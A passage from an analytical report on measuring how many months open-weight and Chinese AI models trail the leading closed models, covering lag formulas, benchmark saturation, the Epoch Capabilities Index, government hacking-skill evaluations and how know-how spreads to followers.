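Exact replication is engineering, because the follower has the design and knows that it works. The follower can still fail, as Meta arguably did when OPT-175B turned out weaker than GPT-3, but that is a failure to carry out a known plan.

Distillation is also engineering, since the method is well known and the leader's model supplies the answers to learn from. It becomes gap-filling when the follower wants more than those answers can teach. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to distillation. The follower then has to build the training tasks itself and work out how to score them.

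Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights doesn't need to replicate the model. Running it takes routine engineering, and stealing the weights takes skills that have little to do with AI research.

Reimplementation is gap-filling when the leader has revealed what kind of method it used, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI did with o1. It would be science if a leader showed a result that no known kind of method could explain. None of the language models discussed so far clearly fits that description. IsoDDE might, but Isomorphic Labs has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell.

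Whether matching a leader's capability is engineering or science depends on how the follower does it. So far it has mostly been engineering, with a good deal of gap-filling. This holds only while there is a leader to follow. A developer that wants to move ahead can use scaling laws to predict part of what a larger model will do, but it has to do science for anything that requires a new idea, because nobody has yet shown that the idea will work.

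## What a lag measures

People who report lags choose the start and end dates in different ways, so a lag can be reported as four months or six for the same models.

### The formula

Suppose a follower releases a model on date D and it scores S on some test. Let T be the earliest date on which any leader's model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The score gap was 9 points, because by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

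An invented series of releases shows how the two measures behave.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Leader 1 | 60 |
| 1 April | Leader 2 | 70 |
| 1 July | Follower 1 | 68 |
| 1 August | Leader 3 | 80 |
| 1 November | Follower 2 | 75 |

Follower 1 scored 68 on 1 July. Leader 2 was the first leader to score at least that much, on 1 April, so the lag is three months. Follower 2 scored 75 on 1 November, and Leader 3 was the first leader to reach that score, on 1 August, so the lag is again three months. But the score gap grew from 2 points on 1 July to 5 points on 1 November, so someone who looked only at scores would conclude that followers were losing ground.

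The lag can mislead too, because leaders' scores rise in steps. Follower 2 scored 71, which puts its lag at three months. If it had scored one point lower, a difference that could easily be luck, Leader 2 would have been the first to match it, and the lag would have been four months longer.

A lag also grows while the follower releases nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count when Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. His figure of 93 days for 3 December adds the 29 days that had passed since then. Both figures are correct, but a lag at release should not be compared with a lag on a later date.

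### Three per cent behind, or several months

On 5 October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3%. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores. On LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

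In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which also reports the 3%, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts China two to three months behind. Inc. Russia reports the 3% alongside a US government estimate from April that put an earlier DeepSeek model about eight months behind. These estimates don't contradict the 3%, which is a difference in scores rather than time. Converting the LiveBench scores into a lag would require the date on which a US model first scored 81.1, which the published accounts don't give.

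If leaders improve at a steady rate, the two measures are related by

lag ≈ score gap ÷ points the leaders gain per month.

A 2.3-point gap on a test means a lag of about two weeks if leaders gain five points a month, and almost five months if they gain half a point a month.

Leaders gain slowly on a test when they can already answer most of it, which can narrow the gap between their scores and followers' scores. On the first and easiest version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, ARC Prize lists V4.1 Flash at 94.5% and Claude Fable 5.1, which Washington Hispanic names as the LiveBench leader, at 97.5%, a gap of 3 points. On the harder second version, the scores are 72.9% and 90.0%, a gap of about 17 points. Even on the first version, V4.1 Flash failed more than twice as often, on 5.5% of the test against 2.5%.

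The lag is distorted less than the score gap near a ceiling, because the gap and the leaders' rate of improvement shrink together. But the lag also becomes less precise there, because a small error in the follower's score can move T by months.

A percentage gap also depends on the scale. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 65, which puts Kimi 28% behind. A few days later, Raschka compared the same models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi scored 337 on that index and Claude scored 368, which puts Kimi 8% behind.

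### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, so no single test can track leaders and followers for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Results from models that took both an older test and a newer one show how much harder the newer one is, so a model can receive a score even if it took only some of the tests.

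The method comes from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers also need comparable marks. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty d for each benchmark. With a third number, a, for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, the expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a = 0.2 (an invented value), a model 8 ECI points above the difficulty scores 83%, which is 33 percentage points higher. A model 16 points above the difficulty scores 96% and one 24 points above it scores 99%, so the same 8-point gap in ECI adds only 3 percentage points there.

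The curve also suggests that the ceiling explains only part of the 3% on LiveBench. At a score of about 82%, a small gain in capability raises the score roughly 60% as much as it would in the middle of the curve, so a gap of 2.3 points would be about 4 points on a test of ideal difficulty. Some LiveBench tasks may be closer to their ceilings than the average, but V4.1 Flash may also be good at what LiveBench tests.

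A score near a benchmark's ceiling is also a poor measure of a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified model of the ECI. A score in the sensitive part of a benchmark's range determined a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% left an uncertainty of about 4 points.

The scale has no natural zero. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Those differences can also change as new results and methods alter the estimates. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 edition, 5.8 points below GPT-5, but 147.3 in the May 2026 edition, only 2.7 points below. A lag calculated from scores in different editions may therefore reflect revised estimates rather than a difference between the models.

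### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI estimates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. These two figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI has put the frontier's recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take more than six months.

The explanation lies mostly in how Epoch AI defines catching up. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tests this by drawing many random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every model's score for each sample. If the open model beats the leader in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having caught up, even if its actual score is lower. When Epoch AI requires a strictly higher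 score, the average lag rises from four months to six, which is close to the lag one would expect from 8 points.

The score gap is the difference between the best closed and best open scores on each day, with no such allowance. The 8 points are therefore the distance to today's leader, and the four months are the time since the leaders clearly passed the follower's level.

Because the frontier rises in steps, the allowance for ties can change the lag more than its size suggests. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2. GPT-5 had passed that level on 7 August 2025 with 150.0, so the strict lag was 173 days. If a difference of 1.8 points counts as a tie, the lag is only 70 days, counted from 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 with 153.5. On a smooth line rising 14 or 15 points a year, an allowance of 1.8 points would shorten the lag by about a month and a half,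 but here it shortens it by 103 days, the full time between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The table repeats this calculation for three dates, using Epoch AI's scores. The last column measures the lag from when a leader is first more than three points ahead, instead of using the statistical test.

| Date | Best open model | Score gap | Strict lag | Lag with a 3-point allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
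| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6.0 points | 173 days | 70 days |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 6.1 points | 153 days | 74 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 points | 191 days | 112 days |

The same scores give an average gap of 8.1 points across all days of the period. The average lag is just under four months with the allowance and about seven months without it. Seven months is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's own figure of six, perhaps because Epoch AI groups or dates models differently, but the pattern is the same.

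The strict rule makes no allowance for noise, which may account for a small shortfall in an estimated score. The 5% rule does, but it counts a follower as level whenever the data cannot show that it is behind. A model that has taken fewer tests has a less certain score and passes more easily, so poor data tend to shorten the lag. The strict rule's figure of six months is therefore safer for claiming that a follower has matched a leader.

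### What biases a lag

Most lags run between release dates, although leaders and followers both hold back finished models, as OpenAI did with o1 and DeepMind with Gopher. The correction for such delays is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the measured lag is four months, the leader's delay is three and the follower's is one, the true lag is six months. Leaders may also never release their best models, as Epoch AI notes, and then T has no date. For open-weight models, there may be two dates to choose from, because a developer may offer a model as an online service before it publishes the weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports a finding by the analyst firm RedMonk that the wait between announcement and weights has been growing, increasingly for commercial reasons. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights, which is the right date for a regulator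 worried about unrestricted copies but makes the developer look slower than it was.

The formula also gives no lag for levels that no follower has reached yet, such as Leader 3's score of 80 in the invented series. An average over matched levels therefore leaves out the waits that are still running, including any that turn out to be very long. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate had this weakness, because it averaged over the scores that both open and closed models had reached. The newer day-by-day method reduces the problem, since the lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. Neither method shows how long followers will take to reach today's leader, which could be longer or shorter if the pace of progress changes.

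Different benchmarks can give different lags for the same models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI limited to hacking skills and found a longer lag than the four months on the general index. The trend in the lag can also depend on the benchmark. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the open models' shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was still 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

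*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. A test that was hard in 2023 can't distinguish between the best models of 2026, and models from 2023 all score near zero on a 2026 test. The choice of test also affects score gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as cited by China Daily, gave a US lead of 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 9% two months later.

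Followers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI observes that open-weight models tend to do worse, relative to closed ones, on benchmarks with private questions, and thinks it plausible that open-weight developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. If so, lags measured on public tests understate how far behind followers are. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in September 2026 "to prevent gaming", and in October it announced an index built mostly on private data. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on benchmarks added in the change. But one of those benchmarks measures how often a model makes things up, so the drop may reflect a real weakness that earlier versions did not test.

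Private tests introduce an error in the opposite direction. Sending secret questions to a model's developer risks exposing them, so some testers run open-weight models through independent hosting companies. Epoch AI's data, for example, include runs of Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks and of GLM-4.7 on Together. A fault in the hosting company's software can lower a model's score without anyone noticing, making the model appear further behind than it is. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis publishes an index of how accurately different services run the same models. Faulty hosting could explain some of the difference between public and private tests.

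Finally, most lags ignore what it costs to run a model. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at $0.94 per task against $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis. For a customer who could spend only a dollar per task, Kimi K3 would have been less far behind than its score suggests, or not behind at all. Conversely, a follower can match a leader's score by letting its model compute for much longer on every question. The ECI doesn't separate these cases, because it gives each model a single score whatever the setting: GPT-5.5 has 158.2 points however long it runs on a question.

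### Three pairs of groups

A lag also depends on who counts as leader and follower. Reports often treat the lag between closed and open-weight models as if it were the lag between American and Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware, for example, uses Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind as its starting point for how far Chinese models may fall behind, noting that many Chinese models are open-weight. But Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed, and the American company Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo.

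In December 2026 the two lags happened to be similar, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was both the best open-weight model and the leading Chinese one. In the summer of 2024 they differed. The best open-weight model was then American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI rated it on par with the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, a leading Chinese model of the time, was 4.5 points behind Claude. Chinese open-weight models have since overtaken American ones. Raschka found the best American one about three months behind.

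The lag between the best and second-best companies is a separate measure, and is usually shorter. Stanford HAI treats convergence among the top models separately from its comparisons of open with closed models and of the United States with China. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI already led when it released an even stronger model, GPT-5.3 Codex, on 5 February 2026. Google passed it 14 days later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI retook the lead after another 14 days with GPT-5.4 Pro. When the lead changes this often, a two-week lag mostly reflects release schedules.

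Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 156.2 points on 16 April, eight weeks after Google passed that level. Anthropic was eight weeks behind when measured by public releases, although it already had the more capable Mythos Preview and had chosen not to release it to the public.

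## Published estimates of the lag

Three organisations have published most of the careful estimates. Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones and lists its findings by date in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills and gives its first public figures for the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models one at a time. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, it assessed a newer Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

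| Published | Source | Who trails whom | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, closed models | Several benchmarks | About a year (5 to 22 months by benchmark) |
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models for consumer graphics cards, all models | General performance | A year or less |
| 2025 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | Open-weight, closed | WeirdML | Over a year for GPT-4's level |
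| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, closed | ECI | 3.5 months |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese, American | ECI | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Open-weight, closed | Review of evidence | Under a year |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, the frontier | CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, closed | ECI | 4 months (6 if ties don't count) |
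| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, closed | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, closed | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, American | CAISI's own set of tests | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, closed | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, closed | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
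| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed | Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |

CAISI names the American model that each Chinese one resembles, and the lags for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates.

### From a year to three months

In November 2024, Epoch AI's clearest example of the lag was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4 and was released 16 months after it. A year later, Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at about three months. Followers had improved by then, but Epoch AI had also changed what it measured.

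For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI drew one rising line for the best closed models and another for the best open ones. It then averaged the time between the lines at every ECI level both had reached, counting a follower as level when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this method, it still took about 14 months for an open model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 did so with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. But the best closed models had improved little in that time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scored only 130, and Llama 3.1 405B came out a month later with 128, close enough to count as level.

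So the same model can be 16 months behind GPT-4 or one month behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first figure is how long open-weight followers took to reach GPT-4's level, and the second is how far behind the newest of them was at release. Knowing how long today's leader will stay ahead requires the first kind of figure, which nobody can calculate until a follower catches up. An average over many levels mixes long waits with short ones, and Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 months has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

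The measured lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A follower four points behind is eight months behind at the slower rate and just under three and a half months behind at the faster one. Some of the fall in the lag after 2024 therefore came from faster progress at the frontier. Followers still had to speed up as much as the leaders to keep the score gap from widening.

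A December 2024 estimate of the lag would have been badly out of date by the end of January 2025. Epoch AI found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. DeepSeek released R1 within weeks of the finished o1. By DeepSeek's own measurement, R1 scored about four points below o1 on GPQA Diamond.

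### The 2026 averages, and China against the United States

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for early 2026 is slightly higher than its estimate for 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence that followers were falling further behind, because four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and because the earlier estimate averaged over levels of capability while the later one averaged over days. The score gap also hardly changed, from 7 points (interval 0 to 14) to 8 points (interval 7 to 11).

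Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, about twice its figure for the lag of open-weight models over much the same years. The Chinese lag is longer mainly because the best open-weight models were often American until mid-2024. By 2026 the two comparisons were almost the same, because the open-weight leaders in Epoch AI's data from late January to late May were all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, then GLM-5.1 from 7 April and Kimi K2.6 from 20 April. A closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, led K2.5 by less than a point for about a week before GLM-5.1 appeared. Four months, or six under the strict rule, is therefore also a fair estimate for China in that period.

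The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of "under a year", which is compatible with nearly every other recent estimate. This is useful as a position that a large group of experts could accept, but it is too broad to show whether the lag is three months or nine.

### Six lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Several organisations tested it within weeks, so comparing their results shows how much of the spread in lag estimates comes from the tests.

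| Judged by | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | All tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
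| AISI | Simulated attack on a network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The shortest estimate comes from a developer, Z.ai, which claimed that GLM-5.2's capability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote. On that test GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind, at least twice as far as Z.ai's claim implies. Followers have a commercial reason to say they are close to the leader. Liang Wenfeng's judgement in 2024 was less flattering, but it was about China's industry as a whole, not his own company, DeepSeek.

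CAISI's overall figure combines nine current tests and several older ones on a single scale, by a method related to the one behind the ECI. On this scale, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds of the stronger model ÷ odds of the weaker model = 10^(difference ÷ 400).

If the weaker model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves about 91% of the tasks, and a model 100 points above it solves about 64%.

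GLM-5.2's results differ greatly from test to test. Here are some of CAISI's scores for it and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight weeks earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
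| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (building working exploits) | 21.4% | 40.7% |

The two models are nearly tied in mathematics, partly because neither has much room left to improve. GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high as the other model on the last three tests. An average lag therefore depends on how many easy tests it includes, and a customer who wants help with homework faces a different lag from one who wants a large program rewritten.

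CAISI took more care than most testers to treat the Chinese model fairly. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI is part of the US government, so it may not be neutral about Chinese competitors, but its hacking results agree closely with the British ones.

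### How AISI tests hacking

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier.

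In the second kind, a model attacks a simulated company network by itself. AISI's main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier in hacking even then. This suggests that followers catch up sooner on single skills than on long tasks that combine them. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

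AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup for them. These models were also much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

### Matching Mythos Preview

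AISI ran its tests before any open-weight model could be compared with the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict how soon followers would reproduce that jump. Two later open-weight models, Kimi K3 and then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, give some idea of the timing. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which is a little over halfway from GLM-5.2's score to GPT-5.5's.

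Anthropic treats GLM-5.3 as the follower it had been expecting. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and that models with similar capabilities had arrived. They counted the five months to the date of their article, not to the release of GLM-5.3. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the time from Anthropic's announcement to Z.ai's release was shorter, probably a little over four months. However, Anthropic had a working Mythos Preview before announcing it, so counting from then would give a longer lag.

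Barry found a longer lag for the same model, GLM-5.3, which scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Fasano and colleagues instead asked whether GLM-5.3 could build complete, working exploits without human help, the ability that had made Mythos Preview remarkable. A model can pass that threshold and still score lower across a range of tests. The threshold matters more to a defender who wants to know when attackers will have such a tool. But Fasano and colleagues' judgement comes from a competitor of Z.ai, in an article that criticises GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, so CAISI's or AISI's measurements deserve more trust where they exist.

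These differences of a month or two are large in this field because models improve quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Anyone can read the questions on a public test, including the people who train models. If the private tests are accurate, the public ones understate the lag by almost half.

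For most benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds at every five percentage points. They measured each lag from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open model did. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each benchmark gave a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers dated each lag by the open model's release so that thresholds that no open model had yet passed would not distort the comparison between years. About 110 lags remained after their checks.

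Those checks are one weakness. Not every model had been tested on every benchmark, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have passed a threshold sooner, and the researchers overruled it in some cases. Chance also affects the measured lag, because the first model to pass a threshold is often one that scored unusually well by luck. If testers try more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances at a lucky score, and the lag looks longer than it is.

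Some of the private tests were also not fully secret. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and testers had sent ARC-AGI questions to closed models over the internet. Both would help closed models and so lengthen the lag measured on private tests.

The pattern in the comparison could arise because followers train for public tests, or because the public and private tests cover different subjects. The private tests included puzzles, long programming tasks and unfamiliar machine-learning problems, while several of the public ones asked school mathematics or factual questions, so followers may just be weaker at unfamiliar problems. This objection applies less to CAISI's two software tests. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI has never published. CAISI ran the model itself,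 so faulty hosting can't explain the larger gap. But these two tests still involve different work, and neither result gives the lag in months.

Some of the longest estimated lags come from WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 tasks. In each task, a model writes a program that learns from unusual data and has five rounds to improve it, with the best round determining the score. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, and that none had yet matched o1. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 fell short, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly equalled DeepSeek without passing it. The essay calls its conclusions tentative because there are so few models at the top.

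Neither kind of test measures ordinary work. The leading companies have more business customers and more feedback from them, so their advantage in such work could be larger than on any benchmark, a suspicion also stated in the 17-benchmark comparison. Nobody has measured this advantage well enough to estimate it in months.

### Models that run on a home computer

Individuals can't necessarily run an open-weight model on their own computers. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and even expensive graphics cards for home computers have only a few dozen gigabytes of memory. To get frontier performance on such a card, a follower has to match the leader with a model perhaps a twentieth of the size.

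In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. More recent scores fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come very close to it two weeks earlier, so the small model was ten to eleven months behind. The model would take up about 17.5 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter, and would then fit on a good consumer card. But compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the 90% interval for the score is wide, from 141 to 151.

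The consumer lag limits how long companies that rent out chips have a chance to notice misuse. Until a capability fits on a home computer, most people who want to use it have to rent chips. After that, they can use it at home without anyone else knowing.

### Growing, shrinking or steady

The lag shortened most clearly early on, from more than a year for open-weight models to reach GPT-4's level to about four months for them to reach o1's in mathematics and programming. Estimates differ on what has happened since. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private tests. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, compared with four to seven months in mid-2026.

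Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. For each of six leading open-weight models, the table shows how much earlier the first closed model with at least as high a score was released, with no allowance for ties.

| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 months |
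| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months |

The lags average just under six months and show no steady trend. However, there are only six models and each score has an error of several points, so a slow change in either direction could go undetected. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks is just under five months and also changes little over time.

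Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis offer an explanation for the disagreement. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. At the start of each, a leading laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. A trend line for the lag that starts in January 2025 is almost bound to rise, because followers had just caught up with the first reasoning models. One that starts three months earlier, just after o1-preview appeared, could well fall.

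They also conclude that the time followers take to catch an era's first closed model halves with each era. To compare models fairly, they ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware that were current when each open model came out. But this trend rests on only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues admit that they chose the benchmarks partly by taste and that judging which model is best at a given time is subjective. A follower that catches an era's first model may also still trail the leader. OpenAI, for example, had announced o3 a month before DeepSeek released R1.

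The newest measurements do not show a lasting change in the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged less at its release in November 2026 than GLM-5.2 did in June, but the two figures come from different indexes and each rests on a single model, so they are not good evidence that the lag is shrinking. Some press reports put China's lag at nine months, but no measurement supports that figure, so it is best treated as a projection.

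The lag has therefore been roughly steady since early 2025, at around half a year on broad tests. It is shorter on well-known public benchmarks and longer on private tests and long tasks. If the cycles are real, the lag will grow again the next time a leader finds a new way to train models, and for the first few months nobody will be able to tell whether the increase is temporary or permanent.

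## How know-how reaches followers

A follower that stays about half a year behind for two years must be learning nearly as fast as the leaders. It learns partly from its own experiments and partly from other developers, through papers, open-weight models, people, products and sometimes theft. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, and that practice has caused the most bitter disputes.

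### Papers, code and open weights

A paper describes an idea, gives evidence that it works and lists some of the settings. Every rival can read it on the day it appears. Delays come before publication, while the developer holds the paper back, and afterward, while readers get the idea to work in their own models. Volunteers invented the Muon optimizer for the NanoGPT speedrun. Less than a year later, in July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with MuonClip, its adaptation of Muon for large training runs.

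An open-weight release with a technical report gives followers more than a paper alone, because they get the exact architecture and can test their own code against it. If a team rebuilds the architecture and loads the published weights, its program should produce the same outputs as the original. With this test, the team can find within hours a mistake that could stay hidden for weeks if it had only a paper. Using the design in a new model still takes preparation and a full training run. Kimi K2 closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3 and appeared about seven months later.

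One release can also lead to others, as in the diffusion cascade that followed GPT-3. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

### Staff who change employer

Employees who change companies bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and what a healthy training run looks like from day to day. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind 14 months before Gopher. Such moves can happen quickly in California, where many of the leading companies are based, because courts there don't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Employees are still not allowed to take documents with them.

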